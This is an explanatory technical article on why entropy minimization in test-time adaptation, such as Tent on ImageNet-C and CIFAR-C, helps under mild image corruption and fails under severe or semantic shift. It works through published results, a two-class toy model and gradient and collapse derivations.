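# Why low prediction entropy stops indicating correct predictions under severe or semantic distribution shift

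## Prediction entropy and adaptation without labels

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs to assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Its accuracy usually drops when later images look different, for example because of fog or a new hospital scanner. Labels for the new images are rarely available, so test-time adaptation methods update the trained model on the unlabelled images it receives in use, without its training data. Many of these methods use entropy minimization, which makes the model's predictions more confident by reducing prediction entropy, a measure of how spread out the class probabilities are. This can help only to the extent that confident predictions tend to be right. That tendency, the entropy–accuracy link, holds for many damaged images but fails for others, and entropy minimization can then make the model worse.

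### Scores, probabilities and entropy

For each image the network computes one score per class, z₁ to z_C for C classes. The softmax function turns these scores, also called logits, into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence, as Shin and Kim (2026) also define it in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. Scores of 2.89, 0 and 0 have exponentials of about 18, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Because the exponential grows fast, a small increase in one score can change the probabilities a lot. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave this as a reason why networks often produce high probabilities for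 wrong answers.

Prediction entropy is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Prediction entropy ranges from zero, when one class has all the probability, to log C, when all C classes are equally probable. For three classes, the maximum is 1.10 with natural logarithms. The table shows three predictions by a classifier choosing among cat, dog and fox. The last column gives −log p for the true class, the loss that ordinary training with labels reduces.

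| Image and prediction | Cat | Dog | Fox | Entropy | Loss with the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat, confident and right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| A cat, undecided | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| A fox, confident and wrong | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 3.00 |

A confident wrong prediction can have exactly the same entropy as a confident correct one, because the entropy formula doesn't use the true label. Only a loss computed with the label distinguishes them. Whether low entropy indicates correctness therefore depends on the model and the images, and has to be measured.

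Much of the evidence concerns confidence instead of entropy. With few classes, the two measures are almost interchangeable. For the ten-class classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), ordering the test images by confidence and by entropy gave a rank correlation that rounds to 1.000. With 1,000 classes, predictions with the same confidence can have very different entropies. A prediction with a confidence of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 if the remaining probability is all on one other class, and 4.15 if it is spread evenly over the other 999.

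### The adaptation loop

Test-time adaptation by entropy minimization repeats a short cycle.

1. A batch of images arrives, say 64 of them.
2. The model computes class probabilities for each image and outputs its predictions.
3. The method computes a loss from these probabilities alone. Here it is the average entropy over the batch, L = (1/B) Σ H(p), where B is the number of images.
4. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how each parameter affects a loss, gives the gradient of L. An optimizer then moves a few parameters θ a small step against it: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is the step size.
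5. The next batch arrives, and the changed model handles it.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) runs this loop with entropy as the only loss. It makes predictions for each batch before updating the model on it, so a batch affects only the predictions for later batches. The updates accumulate as long as images keep arriving.

A model can trivially reduce the entropy of its prediction on a single image to zero by giving all the probability to the class it already ranks highest. Tent makes this harder because its parameters are shared across the batch, so the same changes have to work for many different images. A trivial solution still exists, because a model that assigned every image to the same class with certainty would also have an average entropy of zero.

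Why should unlabelled images improve a classifier at all? Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, start from the standard probabilistic model of supervised learning, in which one set of parameters generates the images and an independent set, θ, determines the label of a given image. In that model, images without labels carry no information about θ. Zhou and Levine get entropy minimization out of it by adding an assumption: the images at test time mostly have one clear label. A classifier that tells cars from bicycles, in their example, will presumably receive pictures with one or the other in them. The adapted parameters are then those that maximize

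log q(θ) − α · (average entropy on the test images)

where q(θ) is an approximate record of how well θ fits the training data, and α sets the weight of the assumption.

Zhou and Levine concede that the assumption does not hold everywhere. Even where it does, it concerns the image, not the model's prediction. A photograph of a bicycle has one clear label, but a model that assigns 99% probability to "car" has just as low an entropy as one that assigns 99% to "bicycle". The term log q(θ) counts against the first model because it penalizes parameters that fit the training data badly. Tent's loss has no such term. Tent instead protects what the model has learned by leaving nearly all the parameters unchanged.

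### Normalization layers

The parameters that Tent does change belong to the normalization layers. Inside an image network, each layer produces a number of channels, and each channel is a grid of values that record how strongly some pattern is present at each place in the image. A normalization layer rescales these values in two steps:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, then y = γx̂ + β

The normalization layer first subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, both computed from the data. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, one pair per channel, which the network learned in training.

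Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, showed that the common kinds of normalization differ only in which values share a mean and standard deviation. Batch normalization pools each channel's values over every image in the batch. Layer normalization pools the values from all the channels of a single image. Group normalization divides the channels of a single image into groups, 32 by default, and pools the values within each group.

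Unlike the other normalization methods, batch normalization uses statistics that depend on which images share a batch. In ordinary use, the network avoids this by applying averages stored from training. Tent discards the stored averages and computes new ones from each incoming batch, which suits them to the new images but makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. Small batches also give poor estimates. When Wu and He trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, reducing the batch from 32 images per processor to two raised its ImageNet error from 23.6% to 34.7% with batch normalization. With group normalization, the error was 24.1% at both sizes.

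Wang and colleagues updated only the scales γ and shifts β for practical reasons. During adaptation, the parameters are all that remains of the training data, and updating millions of them with a loss that uses no labels can move the model far from what it learned. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and each acts on a whole channel in a simple linear way. *MixTTA* (2026) gives much the same explanation for freezing the other weights, which is to avoid overfitting and collapse, where a model assigns nearly all inputs to one class or a few. Zhou and Levine regard the restriction as a heuristic, and their extra loss term lets them update the whole network.

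Updating only a few parameters can still make predictions much worse. In many vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the last normalization layer feeds its output y straight into the linear layer that computes the class scores, z = Wy + b. If the normalization layer's shift parameter β changes by δ, every image's scores change by the same Wδ. The update can therefore favour one class for all images, regardless of their content.

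### Corruption severity and semantic shift

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set made by applying 15 kinds of synthetic damage to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes. The damage falls into four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital), and each kind comes in five strengths, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions.

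Corruption severity, from 1 to 5, sets how strongly a program damages an image. The same severity can be harder for one type of corruption than for another. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging over corruptions. At severity 5, there may be little left to recognize. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of image representations, omits this level because the damage often obscures the target object. The assumption that an image has one clear label is also doubtful in such cases.

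Corruption degrades the image without changing the objects in it or their labels. "Semantic shift" is a looser term for three situations that can mislead a classifier in different ways.

Sometimes distribution shift means that familiar objects appear in an unfamiliar form. The usual example is ImageNet-R, which *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes as 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A sketch of a dog still counts as a dog but has no fur texture.

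The term can also refer to a change in how features correlate with labels. Suppose nearly all waterbirds in the training photographs are swimming, and the classifier relies on the water. A duck in a forest then has the wrong background for its class, even though the image is sharp and the duck itself is unchanged.

The classes that occur may also differ from those in training. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) simulates a mild form of this with a stream of 100,000 noisy ImageNet images, ordered so that the mix of classes changes over time. Kalita and Singh (2026) explain in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that such changes can distort confidence because a classifier's probabilities lean towards the class frequencies of its training data. In the extreme case, the correct class is not one the classifier can choose. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave pictures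 of printed letters to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 92%.

### Two links between entropy and accuracy

Papers on adaptation often report that entropy and error are correlated. This correlation can be across whole datasets or across single images, and the difference matters.

Across datasets, the link means that a model has higher average entropy where it makes more mistakes. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) used this to estimate accuracy without labels in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. Average confidence alone was too optimistic, missing the true accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points over a range of ImageNet classifiers and natural shifts. They then measured how far average confidence fell between familiar and new images, and used synthetic corruptions to learn how much accuracy is lost for a given fall. This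 reduced the error to 5.0 points, or 7.5 with average entropy in place of confidence. The approach worked poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers mislabel them. The confidence-based estimates were off by an average of 38.9 points on this set, and by 29.3 points with natural shifts in place of synthetic corruptions in the learning step.

A method from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) scores individual images, but only to estimate accuracy across a dataset. It sets a threshold on labelled familiar data so that the share of images scoring below it equals the error rate, then estimates accuracy on new data as the share scoring above it. This estimate can be right even if misclassified images score above the threshold. Average entropy can also mislead for whole datasets. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*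 (2023) found that when a classifier does badly on ImageNet-C, its predictions tend to concentrate in a few classes. If those predictions are confident, average entropy is low despite the poor accuracy.

The link between samples, meaning that low-entropy predictions within a dataset are right more often than high-entropy ones, does not follow from the link between datasets. For example, a model might give half the images in set A a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.85, and get 90% of each half right. In set B, its confidences might be 0.65 and 0.55, with 60% of each half right. Average confidence equals accuracy in both sets, yet within either set a more confident prediction is no more likely to be right. Only the link between samples justifies trusting a confident prediction. Entropy minimization depends on this link because lowering a prediction's entropy generally strengthens the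 class that already leads.

The usual measure of this link is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance level is 0.5. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel measured 0.97 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.87 on its hundred-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. Confidence was still far too high, averaging 86%, 80% and 66% on wrong predictions in the three datasets. The more recent classifier in *ShiftGuard* also ranked its predictions well but was overconfident, with an AUROC of about 0.92 and an average confidence of 98.1% against an accuracy of 92.4%. On clean images, the ranking is also hard to improve. Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction's stability under slight rotation, blur and similar changes was a better indicator of errors, and it did worse than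 plain confidence in every family of models.

Shin and Kim measured the AUROC of confidence for unadapted models under several shifts. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over all severities for each of the four corruption categories.

| Test set | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.83–0.85 | 0.85–0.86 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.82 | 0.83 |
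| ImageNet-A | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The link survives corruption and drawings with modest losses. On ImageNet-A it nearly vanishes for ResNet-50.

A good AUROC does not guarantee that most confident predictions are correct, because AUROC does not account for the model's accuracy. Suppose 60% of a model's correct predictions and 10% of its wrong ones pass some confidence threshold, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.86. If the model gets 800 of 1,000 images right, 500 predictions pass and 480 of them are correct. If the images are severely damaged and the model gets only 50 right, 125 predictions pass and 95 of them are wrong.

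## Corrupted images on which confident predictions are mostly right

Wang and colleagues introduced Tent in 2020 and justified its loss with two measurements on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-100 images. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. Average entropy also rose with corruption severity, closely tracking the average loss computed from the true labels.

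Entropy minimization depends on samples with higher entropy being wrong more often within a dataset. Average entropy also rises with corruption severity across datasets. This second relationship makes average entropy useful for estimating how badly a batch of images is damaged, but it gives no reason to expect that lowering the entropy will undo the damage.

Wang and colleagues therefore also compared entropy and loss before and after adaptation, for all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. Both usually fell, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so a large fall in entropy did not reliably come with a large fall in loss.

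### Tent's algorithm

In each pass of the adaptation loop, Tent changes the batch normalization layers in two steps.

1. As the images go through the network, Tent normalizes every channel with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch instead of the stored ones. Later layers compute their statistics from values that earlier layers have already corrected.
2. Tent then takes one gradient step on the average entropy L of the predictions, which changes only the scales and shifts: γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β.

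The method recomputes the statistics for each batch but carries the changes to γ and β over to the next. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images and a step size η of 0.00025. They also tested an offline version, which first updates the model on all the test images and then predicts their classes again with the final parameters.

Leaving out the new statistics increased the error. Updating every parameter, instead of only the scales and shifts, never improved on the unadapted model. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) later made full updates work on a ResNet-50 with a related loss that trains the model on its own predicted labels, but updating only the scales and shifts still gave a lower error.

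### Results on corrupted images

On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues reported an error of 44.0% for Tent, or 42.3% offline, averaged over all corruptions and severities. Re-estimating the normalization statistics without a gradient step gave 49.9%. Without adaptation, a network trained on images with adversarially chosen noise had an error of 50.2%, and adding stylized images to the training lowered it to 47.4%.

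The ranking was the same on the smaller datasets. At severity 5, a 26-layer network misclassified 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C images without adaptation, 17.3% with new statistics and 14.3% with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, the error rates were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from computing new statistics, a step that doesn't use entropy. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested the same kind of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and measured an error of 60.8% without adaptation and 49.3% with new statistics, close to Wang and colleagues' 49.9%. New statistics thus account for about 11 of the roughly 17 percentage points between the unadapted model and Tent.

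A later comparison by Rusak and colleagues confirmed that minimizing entropy reduces error more than updating the normalization statistics alone. They measured errors relative to AlexNet's, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7% unadapted, 62.2% with new statistics and 53.5% with Tent. They got entropy minimization down to 51.6% by tuning the learning rate and the number of passes over the data on four separate corruptions. The tuning mattered because too many passes made the model collapse.

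### Separating the two steps at severity 5

Averages over all severities don't show what happens when the unadapted model is almost useless. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a ResNet-50 with batch normalization on severity 5 alone in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, which introduced the method EATA. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracy. In the last column, Tent restores the original parameters after every update.

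| Corruption, severity 5 | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | Tent with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% | 15.5% | 28.4% | 14.6% |
| Glass blur | 9.8% | 20.0% | 27.3% | 14.6% |
| Contrast | 5.4% | 24.1% | 25.1% | 16.1% |
| Fog | 24.4% | 48.5% | 57.5% | 46.8% |
| Brightness | 58.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% | 64.3% |
| Average of all 15 | 18.0% | 33.5% | 42.6% | 30.6% |

On Gaussian noise, new statistics add 13.3 points and the entropy updates add another 12.9. The split varies a lot between corruptions, and with reduced contrast nearly all the gain comes from the statistics. *Adapt in the Wild* listed the same unadapted figures in 2025, 2.2% for Gaussian noise and 18.0% for the average.

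The version with resets does slightly worse than new statistics alone, so one entropy update on one batch does not help, and Tent's gain has to build up over many batches. At 64 images per batch, the 50,000 images of one corruption make 782 updates. Niu and colleagues also ran Tent on smaller samples of the Gaussian noise images, and accuracy was 13.7% with 256 images, 17.5% with 4,096 and 20.9% with 10,000, although it did not rise at every step in between.

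### Why a source accuracy of 2% need not be fatal

A model that classifies only 2.2% of images correctly may still be able to learn from its own predictions, because its low accuracy is partly due to a mismatch between the noisy images and the stored statistics. This mismatch can be corrected without labels.

Suppose a channel had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 during training, and the corruption multiplies all its values by four. The mean becomes 4 and the standard deviation 2. A value that would have been 1.25 on the clean image is now 5. With the stored statistics, the layer outputs (5 − 1)/0.5 = 8, far beyond anything the next layer received in training. With the new statistics, it outputs (5 − 4)/2 = 0.5, the same as it would have for the clean image.

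Real corruptions are more complex than multiplying by four, but *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) reports the same effect in trained networks. Corruption pushed the internal values outside their training range, and replacing the normalization statistics brought them back. The mismatch compounds from layer to layer. Replacing the statistics in only the last normalization layer made the network perform worse than replacing none.

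Rescaling cannot restore information that the corruption has destroyed. If noise had erased the features the network uses to tell a terrier from a spaniel, the two would still look alike after normalization. Schneider and colleagues found that all 25 network architectures they tested improved on ImageNet-C with new normalization statistics, and concluded that the features these networks rely on must still be present in the damaged images.

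The entropy step on Gaussian noise thus starts from 15.5% accuracy, 155 times chance for 1,000 classes. But about 54 of the 64 predictions in a typical batch are wrong, so it isn't obvious how making them all more confident can help.

Wrong predictions matter less if the model is also unsure of them. Nado and colleagues found evidence of this pattern on ImageNet-C as a whole. Re-estimating the normalization statistics made a ResNet-50 slightly less confident, and its predictions were more often right at a given level of confidence. Re-estimation therefore improves the match between confidence and correctness just before the entropy step, which relies on that match.

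The other part is probably that the mistakes are varied. All images share the same scales and shifts, so a change that favours a wrong class for one image may conflict with the changes that lower entropy on other images, while a change that restores a useful feature helps many images. Neither Niu and colleagues nor Nado and colleagues tested this explanation. It also fails if most of the mistakes fall on the same few classes, because the mistakes then reinforce each other. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to this kind of prediction bias.

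This account can be tested on networks that don't store normalization statistics. Rusak and colleagues compared two versions of a small network on CIFAR-10-C. With batch normalization, replacing the stored statistics and minimizing entropy cut the error from 25.8% to 13.1%. Group normalization computes its statistics from the current image, so there are no stored statistics to replace, and entropy minimization cut the error only from 18.6% to 18.0%.

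### When new statistics do not help

Estimating a mean and a standard deviation takes several images with the same kind of damage. Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images before new statistics beat the stored ones, and 16 to 32 for nearly the full gain. For smaller batches they mixed the two:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test

Here n is the number of test images, and the training mean is weighted as if it came from N images. The variances are combined in the same way. With N = 16, even a single corrupted image improved the results. Tent does not mix in the training statistics, and in Niu and colleagues' tests on Gaussian noise, its accuracy with one image per batch was 0.1%, the chance level.

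The damage also has to be systematic for new statistics to help. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities together and used new statistics, the error barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%. On the natural photographs of ImageNet-A, the error stayed above 99%. They concluded that the main problem there is the features the model learned to use, which rescaling cannot change.

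Replacing the stored averages can lower accuracy when they already suit the images. ImageNetV2 is a newer collection of ordinary photographs, gathered in the same way as the original ImageNet test set, so the stored averages still suit it. When Nado and colleagues replaced these averages with estimates from small batches, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell from 62.0% to 58.3%.

### Confidence after adaptation

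New statistics made the model less overconfident on ImageNet-C, but entropy minimization is designed to make predictions more confident. Rusak and colleagues measured its effect with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. On ImageNet-C, this error rose from 2.3 points for the unadapted ResNet-50 to 10.6 after entropy minimization, and at severity 5 from 2.9 to 18.7.

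The exact sizes may be wrong, since the paper prints identical numbers for a second adaptation method, possibly through a copying error. The direction is expected, because a loss that rewards confidence raises it on wrong predictions as well as right ones. Low entropy after adaptation is therefore weaker evidence of a correct prediction than the same entropy was before. Accuracy can still improve, as it did here.

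### From handwritten digits to house numbers

Wang and colleagues also reported a case in which Tent made the model worse. They used two digit datasets with the same ten classes. MNIST contains grey handwritten digits on a plain background, and SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers.

A model trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST had an error of 18.2%. New normalization statistics reduced it to 15.7%, and one pass of Tent over the test images reduced it to 10.0%. The error kept falling with further passes, to 6.5% after 100.

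In the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN's photographs of house numbers, adaptation raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Guessing would give an error of 90%. The photographs contained enough information to do better, since a method that trained on the labelled MNIST images and the unlabelled SVHN images together reached an error of 38.7%.

The model that failed started at 28.7% accuracy, while the ResNet-50 that Tent improved on Gaussian noise started at 2.2%, which is the opposite of what one would expect from source accuracy alone. The number of classes explains part of this, because 2.2% is 22 times chance among 1,000 classes, while 28.7% is just under three times chance among ten.

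The kind of shift probably matters as well. A network trained to read house numbers has learned to handle variation in colour, lighting and clutter, so plain handwritten digits are easy for it. Training only on clean strokes doesn't require features that separate a digit from its surroundings. New means and standard deviations cannot supply those features, and the entropy updates then strengthen whatever predictions the network happens to make. Wang and colleagues did not report the error after new statistics alone for the shift from handwritten digits to house numbers, nor how often the confident predictions were right, so their results don't show which step caused the harm.

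### A condition-by-condition test in 2026

Most papers on adaptation report averages, which can hide losses on individual corruptions. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) examined each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C separately. They used one publicly available network, a WideResNet trained on clean CIFAR-10, with 10,000 images per condition in batches of 200. Each method started from a fresh copy of the network in every condition and received the same batches.

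| Severity | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% | 87.6% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% | 81.4% |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average, and the gain grew with each step in severity. The gain was 28.0 points for noise, 15.4 for blur, 8.4 for digital damage and 5.1 for weather. The hardest condition was impulse noise at severity 5, where the unadapted network was 27.1% accurate. New statistics raised accuracy to 63.7%, and Tent raised it to 67.0%. Most of Tent's gain came from the new statistics, as in Wang and colleagues' tests on the same dataset. At severity 5, they accounted for 23.1 of the 24.9 points gained.

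Tent lowered accuracy in six of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The unadapted network was already right at least 90% of the time in these cases. The losses were small, for example 1.14 points for brightness at severity 1.

Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that sharpening predictions that are already good can improve them only a little and may overshoot. In their results, replacing the normalization statistics seems to explain more of the loss. Doing this without any entropy update accounted for 0.79 of the 1.14 points lost, and it lowered accuracy in seven conditions, compared with six for Tent. On fog at severity 2, the entropy updates raised accuracy by more than replacing the statistics had lowered it.

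The next experiment tested whether damage builds up when the model is never reset. The stream had 256 batches at severity 5, split into blocks of 32 with one corruption per block, and cycled through six corruptions. Gaussian noise and motion blur each came up twice, with 160 batches of other corruptions in between. Tent showed no sign of collapse. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise was 74.4% the first time and 76.4% the second, and its accuracy on motion blur went from 86.5% to 86.7%.

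These results are reassuring only for similar conditions. The stream was short, with a third as many batches as a single ImageNet-C corruption fills at Tent's usual batch size. The task had ten classes, and the network was right more than half the time at severity 5 even before adapting. Guha Majumdar and Saha also did not record the entropy of individual predictions, so their results show where Tent helped, but not whether confident predictions were right more often there than where it did harm.

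### What the correlations leave open

Researchers know that low-entropy predictions on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are mostly right because these datasets have labels. In deployment there are no labels, and entropy alone cannot confirm that such predictions are still mostly right. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) gives a short proof for two classes. Let z be the model's score for an image and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) the probability of the first class. Reversing the sign of z swaps the two class probabilities, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), and entropy is the same for p and 1 − p.

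Entropy therefore depends only on the size of the score, while the score's sign determines the predicted class. Two classifiers can agree on most images but give opposite answers, with equal confidence, on one group. Their average entropy is identical, even if one is right about the whole group and the other is wrong about all of it. Minimizing entropy therefore does not favor the better classifier, and the starting predictions determine which one it ends up near.

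On corrupted photographs, those starting predictions are usually good enough. The objects and labels are the same as in the clean images, much of the damage is a shift and rescaling of the model's internal values, and the features the model learned still correspond to the right classes. The correlations on CIFAR-100-C were measured under these conditions, so they are not evidence about shifts in which the features correspond to different labels or the correct class is missing from the model's list.

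A rise in average entropy would not reveal such a change either, because entropy measures how unsure the model is, not why. A higher error rate also doesn't mean that Tent can help. Wang and colleagues tried Tent on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which are newly collected test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models make more mistakes on both than on the original test images, and Tent did not reduce those mistakes.

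## A two-class model of how errors become confident

On corrupted photographs, confident predictions are usually correct and entropy minimization usually helps. A classifier with one feature and two classes is enough to show how a larger shift of the same kind can make confident predictions usually wrong and cause entropy minimization to usually hurt.

### One feature, two classes

Suppose the classifier receives a single number x for each image. For class A, x follows a normal distribution centred at −2, and for class B one centred at +2. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. The best classifier uses the logarithm of how much more likely x is under B than under A:

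z = [(x + 2)² − (x − 2)²] / 2 = 4x

The probability of B is σ(4x), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) as before, and the boundary between the classes is at x = 0. An image at x = 0.5 has a score of 2, so the classifier predicts B with 88% confidence.

Suppose a new camera adds the same amount to every x, and the classifier stays as it was. The shift loses no information. The two classes are still as far apart as before, so a classifier with its boundary moved by the same amount would still get 97.7% right.

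| | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres of A and B | −2 and 2 | −1 and 3 | 1 and 5 |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 92.0% | 57.9% |
| Accuracy on class A | 97.7% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| Share of images classified as B | 50.0% | 57.9% | 92.1% |
| Average confidence | 97.7% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Confidence on A when correct | 98% | 94% | 81% |
| Confidence on A when wrong | 75% | 81% | 94% |

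After a shift of 1, most errors are images of class A that are now slightly above the boundary. The classifier is less sure of them than of its correct predictions. After a shift of 3, the centre of class A has crossed the boundary. The classifier now confidently misclassifies typical images of A and correctly classifies only unusual ones, far below the centre of their class.

Class A centres at −1 and +1 are equally far from the boundary, so the distribution of entropy over class A is the same under both shifts, but accuracy on the class is 84.1% under one and 15.9% under the other. Within class A, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions by confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.20, well below chance.

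The AUROC over both classes is still 0.89 after the shift of 3. Class B is now so far from the boundary that its predictions are nearly all correct and extremely confident, which hides the reversal in class A. Only 61% of predictions with confidence above 90% are correct, compared with 96% after the shift of 1.

### Which way the boundary moves

Let entropy minimization change only the position b of the boundary, so that the score becomes 4(x − b), with b = 0 at the start. This is a simple version of changing the shift β in a normalization layer. With two classes, the entropy changes with the score at the rate

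dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p), where p = σ(z)

The rate is zero for an image exactly on the boundary. It is largest at a confidence of about 82% and falls quickly as confidence rises further. At x = 5, the centre of class B after the shift of 3, the score is 20 and the rate is about 0.00000004. Class B therefore has almost no influence on the update, even though it supplies most of the correct predictions.

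Lowering the entropy of the prediction for an image means moving the decision boundary away from that image. With many images, the boundary moves towards the side where fewer images lie close to it.

After the shift of 1, more of the images near the boundary lie below it. Most of these belong to class A, and the classifier labels them correctly. The boundary moves up and settles at x = 1, halfway between the two centres, and accuracy returns to 97.7%.

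After the shift of 3, both centres lie above the boundary, so the boundary moves down, away from its best position at x = 3. The wrong predictions contribute 2.8 times as much to the first step as the correct predictions that push it up. The images only get sparser further down, so the boundary keeps moving until the classifier assigns everything to class B and is right half the time.

The change happens at a shift of about 2, when the centre of class A reaches the boundary and accuracy is still about 75%. Entropy minimization can therefore start to do harm while the unadapted model's accuracy is well above chance.

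### The gradient with more than two classes

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, derive the same gradient for any number of classes. Increasing the score z_k changes every probability, because the softmax probabilities must add up to one:

∂pⱼ/∂z_k = pⱼ(1[j = k] − p_k)

Here 1[j = k] is one if j and k are the same class and zero otherwise. Applying the chain rule to H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ gives

∂H/∂z_k = −Σⱼ (log pⱼ + 1) pⱼ (1[j = k] − p_k)

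The terms with +1 cancel, and Σ pⱼ log pⱼ is −H, which leaves

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.898. The table shows a descent step of size 1 applied directly to the scores.

| Class | Probability | Gradient | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.232 | +0.232 | 0.677 |
| Second | 0.3 | +0.092 | −0.092 | 0.245 |
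| Third | 0.1 | +0.140 | −0.140 | 0.078 |

The entropy falls to 0.807. The cross-entropy loss, −log p, falls from 0.51 to 0.39 if the first class is correct, but rises from 1.20 to 1.41 if the second is correct. The step is the same in both cases because the gradient doesn't depend on the label.

The leading class always gains the most. Kang and Guo prove this from the fact that the entropy H is at least −log p, where p is the leading class's probability, so log p + H cannot be negative for that class. For any less probable class, both p and log p + H are smaller. If log p + H is still positive, the product of the two is smaller, so the class's score rises less. Otherwise its score does not rise.

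A step on one image's scores alone thus widens the gap between the higher-scoring class and the other, so it can never change the prediction. If adaptation worked on each image separately in this way, accuracy would stay the same.

Predictions do change in practice because the images share parameters. Suppose the shift of 1 moves an image of class A to x = 0.4. The classifier wrongly predicts B with 83% confidence, and the image's own gradient would make the error worse. But the gradients from the other images move the boundary to x = 1, which changes this image's score from 1.6 to −2.4, and the prediction becomes A with 92% confidence.

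The same mechanism creates new errors after the shift of 3. An image of class A at x = −0.5 is one of the few that the classifier still gets right, with 88% confidence. Once updates on the other images move the boundary down to x = −1, the classifier predicts B for this image, again with 88% confidence. Whether shared updates correct errors or spread them depends on which predictions dominate near the boundary.

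### A lower bound on collapse

Kang and Guo also prove what happens when every image in a batch ranks the same class k first. The average probability of that class over the batch, p̄_k, satisfies

p̄_k ≥ exp(−L)

where L is again the average entropy of the batch. The proof has two steps.

1. For a single prediction, no probability exceeds the largest one, p_max. Each −log pᵢ is therefore at least −log p_max, and so is their weighted average H. Rearranging gives p_max ≥ exp(−H).
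2. Since every image ranks class k first, p_max is its probability for class k. Averaging over the batch gives p̄_k ≥ average of exp(−H). The function exp(−x) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this average is at least exp(−L).

If the average entropy has fallen to 0.1, the shared class must have an average probability of at least exp(−0.1), or 0.905. At an average entropy of 0.01, the minimum is 0.990. The bound is exact when predictions are completely certain, where it equals 1, and when they are completely even, where it equals 1/C for C classes. It can be loose in between. For example, if every image in a batch has the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the bound guarantees an average probability of only 0.41, while the actual average is 0.6.

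All images must rank the same class first for the batch to count as collapsed, because a batch with confident predictions spread evenly over ten classes also has an entropy near zero. Once a batch meets this condition, descent on the scores preserves it, since each image's leading class only extends its lead. If the ten classes are equally common, at most about 10% of the predictions in such a batch can be correct.

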